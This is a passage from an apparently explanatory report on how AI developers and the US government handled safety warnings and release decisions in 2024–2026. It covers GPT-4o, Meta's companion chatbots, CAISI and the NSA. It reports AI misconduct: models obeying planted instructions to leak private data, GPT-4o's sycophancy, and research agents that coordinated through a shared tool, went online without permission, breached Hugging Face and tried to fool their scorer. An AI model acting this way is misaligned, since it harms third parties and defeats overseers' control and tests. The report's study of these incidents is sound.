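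A rating below the threshold affects which safeguards a model gets. On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High for cyber risk. It gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors rather than Astra's. In one test, the models came across a message board with instructions to do something improper, such as disclose private information. GPT-6 Sol obeyed in 11% of samples and Astra in none. Sol behaved worse in this test but got lighter safeguards because it was less capable, which is defensible only if OpenAI set the threshold between High and Critical correctly.

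Developers also choose how to present results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, listed Astra's better alignment as one of the most important facts about the release but did not mention how often the model suspected it was being tested. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. By then, customers who had read only the launch-day summary had already started using the model.

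## Release decisions in insider accounts, court records and investigations

Former employees, lawsuits and accident investigations sometimes reveal what staff told executives before a launch. A dated email can show that someone gave a warning, who received it and how they replied.

These sources over-represent failures, because reporters and prosecutors look into launches that went wrong. Suppose a company receives 100 internal warnings and acts on 90. If 10% of the ignored warnings become public, but only 1% of the others do, outsiders will hear on average of 1 warning that the company ignored and 0.9 that it acted on. They would conclude that the company ignores about half its warnings, when it ignores a tenth.

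The people who supply this evidence also have interests. A former employee may have lost the argument they describe or gone to work for a rival, and a state attorney general quotes the emails that help the state's case. The most reliable facts are usually the ones that both sides accept.

### Early releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its products, so both companies can influence when the public first gets access to a new model. In 2021 they set up a review process under a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the board was to examine powerful models before their first release or their use in a product.

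Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft reportedly went ahead against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. The New Yorker's reporters conducted more than 100 interviews and read internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, former OpenAI leaders who later founded rival companies.

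In February 2023 a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation in which Bing's chatbot claimed to love him and to want to escape its limits. Users in India had apparently used the chatbot in a test months earlier, Fortune (2023) reported. That test could have served as a safety analysis. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing at first the test or what it might have learned from it. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Business Today (2023).

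Microsoft's description of the board lists GPT-4 among the models it reviewed. That is compatible with the New Yorker's account if the review came after the Indian test but before the wider launch. In that case, the review came too late to affect the model's first users, and the board's approval was a weak safeguard because one partner could give the public access to a model without it.

In 2024, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol for GPT-4o to meet the May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three people who spoke to the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal). OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said, as quoted by Windows Central.

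OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In a separate statement that year, it said more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o's risks. But a member of its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". The tests took one week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

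Both sides therefore accept that the schedule was tight. The complaint is that testers had too little time, not that executives ignored a dangerous result. A week could be enough to test a model far below every threshold. The party invitations show that leaders expected a clean result, but a party is easy to cancel, so they do not show what leaders would have done about a bad one. The main danger of a fixed date is that testers run out of time and report no problem, and executives treat this as if full testing had found none.

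### User ratings against testers' doubts

OpenAI has described its own decision to override its testers' doubts. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update passed review.

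For each candidate update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one.

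The automated test results generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these subjective doubts against the favourable figures and launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

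The A/B test was poor evidence against this fault, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose the testers' unease implied a 30% chance that something was seriously wrong, and that a flattering update wins 90% of A/B tests while a sound one wins 60%. A win should then raise the estimated chance of a fault from 30% to 39%. Executives who took the result as reassurance would have become less worried when they should have become more worried.

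OpenAI's account of the cause makes this more likely. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' preferences had probably helped cause the fault, and they then helped the update pass.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, ordinary use had shown the company that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to test some updates on volunteers before release.

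Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* took the missing test and the testers' remarks as signs that OpenAI had released the update prematurely. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, and OpenAI's admission is more credible because it is embarrassing. But the company did not disclose how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If such unease was rare, OpenAI should have given the remarks far more weight. If it was common, managers could not have halted every launch that prompted it, and the useful reform would be to turn the unease into a specific test.

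### Meta's companion chatbots

A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, produced a more direct record of disagreement between safety staff and a chief executive. Torrez accuses Meta of failing to protect children from sexual material and approaches on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 the court released emails and messages about Meta's AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Reuters described these records in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

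Meta released the companions in early 2024. That January its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic companions presented as minors, writing that this was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, doubted whether Meta wanted its companions to become known for sexual conversations with teenagers, and predicted a backlash.

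According to the documents, Mark Zuckerberg supported some restrictions and opposed others. A message from February 2024 relayed his view that Meta should block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and prevent adults from creating underage romantic companions. He agreed with his safety staff on the second point. But notes of a meeting on 20 February recorded that he wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and non-censorship. In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One said that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, and that the AI group's leaders had answered that the decision was Zuckerberg's.

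New Mexico argues that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Meta replied that the state had cherry-picked the documents, and that even this selection showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users. The filing cites no messages from Zuckerberg himself, only documents recording what other people understood him to want. A product leader who wanted to end an argument could have overstated how firm he was.

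The warnings nevertheless reached senior people in the company, and its leaders appear to have adopted some of the advice and rejected the rest. This looks more like a judgement about the product than a failure to pass the warnings on. Meta later changed its terms under outside pressure. After Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company's internal guidelines allowed romantic conversations with children, Meta said that the passage was an error and that it was revising its rules. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to the companions until it had built a new version.

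Nearly two years passed between the employees' messages about parental controls and that withdrawal. The employees had identified the problem in writing before or around the launch, so a lack of analysis cannot explain the delay.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to pause some of its training. The breach involved an internal decision to keep a cyber evaluation running. A research model that OpenAI never released carried out most of the attack.

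Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew a timeline from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software tool as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

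The agents used the tool so heavily that it became unstable on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders who made these decisions did not know that the agents had been communicating with one another. The agents found a new way onto the internet on 8 July, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July.

Several employees therefore knew parts of the warning, but that information did not reach the people who decided to resume. The on-call staff in June were probably judging only whether a single alert justified halting a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to behave like attackers. Unless someone had told them about the earlier sightings, they may have had little reason to see a pattern.

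For days after the attack, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents only on 20 July, after another internal alert. OpenAI conceded that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

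Staff had seen agents go online without permission about six weeks before the breach. This was a failure of the barrier meant to make the test safe, and it should have raised doubts about the whole evaluation, even if no one could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. Hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were, since a large company's security monitors raise many alerts and most come to nothing.

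### What the investigations left out

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate as well. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning. They reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

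Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This is reassuring about the agents' conduct, which they investigated, but it doesn't cover managers' conduct.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. The spring sightings, the June alert, the days leading up to the decision to resume and OpenAI's own process for investigating the incident were all out of scope.

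OpenAI's 37-page report covers a longer period, but the company wrote that the report focused on technical lessons and that a separate review of how staff respond to such incidents was continuing. Its plan of action covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The report describes what the June responders decided, but not what they knew, whom they told or whether they had the authority to stop the test.

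Forlini pointed out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The same article notes that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market. The research model behind the breach was never put on the market.

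OpenAI could reasonably publish the technical lessons first, since other developers needed them quickly. It also gave outsiders more access than companies usually allow, which METR praised as a precedent. But OpenAI chose the dates and subject of an investigation into itself, and the weeks it excluded matter more than the week investigators studied for learning whether warnings reach decision-makers.

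### Congress and the states

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026 and called its leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He objected in particular that testing continued after the company detected the behaviour. He sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senators from both parties made separate requests for information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

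At a hearing Hawley chaired on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents now do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked for more public reporting of incidents. Hawley wanted developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended with no agreement on what to do next.

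Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. California followed with an investigation and a subpoena in September, and sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blamed a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

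According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. The complaint also says OpenAI had made only 27 of the cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that cites NBC News. The other cases may have been minor, but an outsider who relied on the company's disclosures would have known about no more than a third of all the cases.

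According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. The comparison with other laboratories has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during testing, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed specific signs.

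A central dispute is what OpenAI knew. California's lawsuit alleges that the company "knowingly" tested its models without adequate safeguards, while OpenAI says the leaders who made the decisions were unaware of the agents' communications. Both could be true, since leaders might have known that the safeguards were weak without knowing that agents had already got around them. Internal messages from late June and early July would help settle this, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over such messages, as New Mexico's did with Meta.

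Florida makes a broader allegation in its own suit against OpenAI and Altman, claiming that the company suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* that the state later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. These are also one side's claims, and an announcement of a lawsuit is weaker evidence than the emails filed in New Mexico, which readers can check against Meta's reply.

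### Interviews and surveys of staff

Interview studies give some idea of whether such cases are unusual, because researchers choose people by their jobs and not by whether a launch went wrong. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues interviewed about 25 technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. They found ethical concerns hard to quantify, while their employers rewarded measurable results. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers depended on.

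The first two obstacles match the two GPT-4o releases. Testers had to work to a fixed date in one case, and in the other they had only a vague unease to set against user ratings. The third may help to explain how a company can lose track by July of something it knew in May. On this evidence, a warning is more likely to affect a release if it arrives early, includes a measurement and comes from someone the product team already trusts, conditions that have little to do with how serious the danger is.

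For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many said their employers acted on ethical problems mainly after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Meta's changes to its AI companions followed that pattern.

*It's About Power* (Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software workers in general and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns at work, and found that lack of authority was a common difficulty. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because of their employers' incentives or their own insecure positions. Someone who fears losing a job or a visa may mention a problem once and then let it drop.

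These samples are small, and people with a grievance may be more willing to give an interview. The researchers mostly studied fairness, privacy and similar concerns in ordinary software, before companies ran hundreds of autonomous agents at once. Testers of frontier models may have more influence than the people in these studies, since safety frameworks give some of them a formal route to senior executives. They may also face more commercial pressure.

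The studies suggest why it matters who has to justify a decision. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff would have needed a reason to stop an evaluation that their colleagues wanted to finish. Since the breach, OpenAI has expected staff to pause work after a top-priority alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. An employee who is unsure no longer has to persuade colleagues before stopping a test, but the rule helps only if the monitoring software gives the alert top priority.

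## Which US agency controls AI testing

An OpenAI employee with a warning could at least take it to a manager in the same company. By contrast, US government testers work for one department, while many of the officials who shape AI policy work elsewhere. In 2026, these officials argued over who should control the testing.

CAISI's position was weak from the start. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under an executive order that President Trump revoked on the day he returned to office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and complained that officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, but its main duties stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI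 Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that these duties included voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations.

### A new director and three new agreements

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked at Anthropic. Unnamed sources were more cautious, telling the Wall Street Journal that some officials felt the dispute was behind the removal.

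Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over CAISI. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI could therefore already do classified testing when the President gave the leading role to an intelligence agency a month later.

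The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website later that month. The department did not explain why, but unnamed sources told the Journal that White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI. CAISI continued testing models.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the May draft with the final text. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.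 The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

### Who does what under the June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its section on frontier models puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had 60 days to complete two tasks, in consultation with the White House chief of staff, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. Commerce was to take part through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which is part of NIST.

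The first task was to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Before designating a model, the NSA's director must consult officials including the science adviser and the head of CISA. Commerce and NIST have a say in the design of the process, but the director does not have to consult anyone from either when applying it to a model.

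The second job was to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive it next.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that companies could not opt out of NSA oversight. This is true only in that the NSA can measure any model it can obtain, including one already on sale. The order gives it no power to demand a model before release.

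The order also provided no new money and did not make clear which organisations would carry out technical work such as building the benchmarks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI's staff could in principle run many of the tests while the NSA's director made the determinations. But a national security memorandum that Trump issued three days later suggested otherwise, since its section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI, the Journal reported.

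### The publication halt and the secret framework

Within days of the executive order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing, according to the Journal's article, carried by Hindustan Times. The article's unnamed sources described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who both wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. Other officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order set up a new group to do what CAISI already did.

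The halt was probably incomplete. In July NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that CAISI had published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. Z.ai released that model on 16 June, after the Journal's article, so CAISI must have published at least one assessment after officials reportedly told it to stop. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or allowed some publications case by case. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped appearing, and in November AP still described the publications as stopped.

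CAISI's position weakened in other ways that summer. When the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software flaws, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, NDTV reported. Fall resigned as director in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. A Commerce official indicated that the department had always seen the appointment as temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI.

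By August the administration had finished the voluntary framework, according to a White House official cited in The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*. Under the framework, the government would ask companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to submit their most advanced models for cybersecurity tests, such as checking whether a model could break into outside networks. The government did not publish the text. On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers had attacked the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc".

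Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was in talks with developers. He did not say which companies were involved or whether the programme was fully running. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the NSA also wants to acquire and use new AI models faster. It would therefore be testing products it hopes to use, possibly for hacking skills that a civilian tester has less reason to welcome.

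By then, the White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, the releases for which an early warning matters most.

Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the government's AI evaluation framework under freedom-of-information law and sued to get it. In September the government handed over 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages showed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, described the framework as a way of deciding which models "can be released", but nobody outside the government can check that description against the text.

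### The White House moves closer

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Clayton was to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the US ahead in AI.

A week or so later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the report, an unnamed senior Commerce official also said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. That would have been around April,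 before the new testing agreements and the executive order.

On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the White House arrangement had begun informally, with CAISI officials recently asked to report to a White House office. AP cited two unnamed former government officials. The October and November accounts came from different kinds of source but agree on the direction of the change, which makes the change more believable. Neither account includes a document showing what the staff must send to the White House or whether officials there can alter it.

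### Testing, seeing, publishing and deciding

These disputes concern four separate powers, and CAISI did not lose all of them.

| Power | Before June 2026 | By November 2026 | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | CAISI, by agreement with developers | CAISI and the NSA | Executive order, NSA deputy director |
| See the results | CAISI and the developer | Also security agencies, with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Executive order |
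| Publish the results | CAISI | CAISI only with permission, if at all | Unnamed officials, and the lack of new reports |
| Decide on release | Developer | Developer, though the NSA's director decides which models are covered | Executive order |

CAISI seems most likely to have kept the power to test AI models. In July, two sources told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it always had. Whichever agency does this work, there is still no standard way to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told AP that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, for example, and could miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

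Whether test results affect deployment decisions depends more on whether the developer sees them than on whether they are published. If the NSA tells a developer about a dangerous ability two weeks before launch, the developer can act on the warning even if nobody else hears of it. But the order lets officials decide when sharing is appropriate, so a developer that submits a model has no clear right to see the assessment.

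CAISI never had a firm right to publish. Its early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. It published at its own discretion, so the practice was easy to stop. The halt also makes it harder to measure how often safety warnings affect deployment decisions, because counts like the Belfer Center's cannot include unpublished warnings.

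Formal authority over the final deployment decision did not change, but the government can use other powers to block a model. It did so in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision.

### Arguments for each side

Secrecy has an obvious justification in cybersecurity, because a detailed report on how well a model attacks power stations could help attackers choose their tools. The NSA can also compare the model's methods with what it knows about foreign hackers. Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. AP reported that some people also think CAISI would gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the President.

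These arguments support giving the NSA a large role in cyber tests. They are weaker reasons to stop CAISI from publishing results, since it could report a model's general level of skill and leave out the methods. They also have little bearing on dangers outside cybersecurity, such as help with biological weapons, which the order's benchmarks do not cover.

OpenAI has been CAISI's most prominent defender. In June it called for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's sophisticated testing and relationships with leading companies. CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because a tester it knows well, with no power to delay a launch, is likely to cause it less trouble than an intelligence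 agency.

Other defenders care more about public accountability. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions publicly. Critics also fear that the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. They have not pointed to a case of this, and outsiders would have trouble spotting one if the findings stay unpublished.

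Sacks took a third position, warning that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whichever agency ran it. His worry has some basis in theory, since officials who are blamed for harm but lose little from delay can be too cautious. Under the June order, though, the NSA cannot refuse anything, and a developer that finds 30 days too long can decline to take part. Informal pressure is the more realistic danger for developers, since a company that depends on federal contracts may not feel free to decline.

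### Why CAISI lost ground

The lack of a statute made CAISI easy to push aside. No law obliges developers or other agencies to listen to it, and the administration could rename it, replace its director and restrict its publications without asking Congress. But CAISI also lacked a statute in 2024 and 2025, when it kept its role, so something else must explain the timing. A statute would not have been enough on its own either, since NIST has one and the order still gave it only a consulting role.

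Anthropic's Mythos model is a good explanation for the NSA's new role and much of its timing. The model's hacking skills alarmed officials in April and made secret knowledge about cyberattacks more valuable. This does not explain why CAISI had to take down an announcement about its testing agreements, even though those agreements allowed classified testing.

CAISI's small budget probably made it a weaker rival, but it does not explain the transfer well. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold in May that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power for rigorous testing. If officials had mainly wanted to fix those shortages, they could have asked for more money for CAISI, but the order relied on existing funds.

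Hostility to Anthropic is a good explanation for Burns's removal but a poor one for what followed, because the agreements that disappeared from the website were with three other companies. The feud also hurt the NSA, the agency that gained most from the order. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency lost access to the model in June.

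Personal access to the President is an explanation that fits more of the record. The signing was delayed after Sacks and others reportedly telephoned Trump, and the final order shortened the review period. Cairncross works in the White House and Bessent is in the cabinet, while CAISI's director reports to the head of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary. Most of the evidence about who persuaded whom comes from unnamed officials, who may exaggerate the influence of their allies or rivals, but the change in the text between May and June supports at least part of their account.

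Developers preferred a tester they already knew. This helped CAISI and may have helped keep it open, but it did not prevent the centre's losses.

*Bureaucracy* (1989), by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, helps explain why a dispute like this can be bitter even when little money is involved. Wilson argued that agency heads often value autonomy over bigger budgets. They resist rivals who try to take over their main task, and they are wary of joint ventures. His account fits the officials who resented a new group for doing CAISI's work, but not Lutnick, if he really invited two White House officials to help run a unit of his own department. Lutnick may have judged that CAISI would have more influence with their backing.

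*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, examines cases where several agencies share one area of responsibility. It distinguishes between having to consult another agency and having to obtain its agreement. The June order requires only consultation, so the lead agencies can proceed over NIST's objections. Freeman and Rossi see some value in overlap because agencies bring different expertise to a problem. On that view, the government could let both the NSA and CAISI test models and settle in writing which results go to whom. The NSA might handle classified cyber tests while CAISI published its findings on other risks.

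### The British arrangement

UK AISI also lacks regulatory powers, so comparing it with CAISI helps to show what a testing body can do without them. UK AISI is much larger, with more than three times as many staff. AP reported that CAISI's $10 million a year was about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI in 2026, including half of a two-year federal loan of $10 million, and almost six times as much for UK AISI. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

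The institute also has closer links to the head of government and the intelligence services. Transformer reported in July that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute has moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government.

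A technical tester can therefore work close to political leaders and spies without being sidelined. Britain brought people with security experience into the testing body, whereas the US order gave the key decision to a security agency. The US arrangement could still become more like Britain's if the White House gives CAISI's officials more influence over policy. The result would be quite different if those officials moved to the White House mainly so that others could control what they say.

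Transformer reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that UK AISI has a more visible effect, but it is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because CAISI may have passed on findings that the companies could not publish. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work, so the publication may favour a stronger testing agency.

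UK AISI has more money and better access to ministers than its US counterpart, but it still did not finish its work on GPT-5.5 and Astra. Neither advantage gives a tester more time before a launch unless the developer agrees to wait.

### Bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing duties into law. In late June, the House Science Committee raised the bill's authorised funding for CAISI to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a procedural rule capped the figure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this money CAISI could do much the same work "but maybe a little bit better". The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. One argument for moving it is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with a tester's duty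 to report dangers.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, separate it from NIST, and have it license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. By July the draft had little chance of passing in the current Congress, because it would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept. Neither measure had become law when Transformer described them.

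A third proposal would do more to connect testing with release decisions. Gottheimer, a Democrat, and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to let the NSA review powerful models for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers before release, under rules written by the Commerce Department. A developer could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed review team could lose the power to enforce its recommendations.

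All three proposals will have to start again if they do not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and many voters told pollsters that AI had influenced their choice, but it is still unclear what any legislation will look like, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders have also reportedly lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their committees' work.

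## Two US government interventions: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 left release decisions with developers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both interventions changed who could use a model and when, but it is much less clear that a safety analysis was the reason for either.

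### From launch to return

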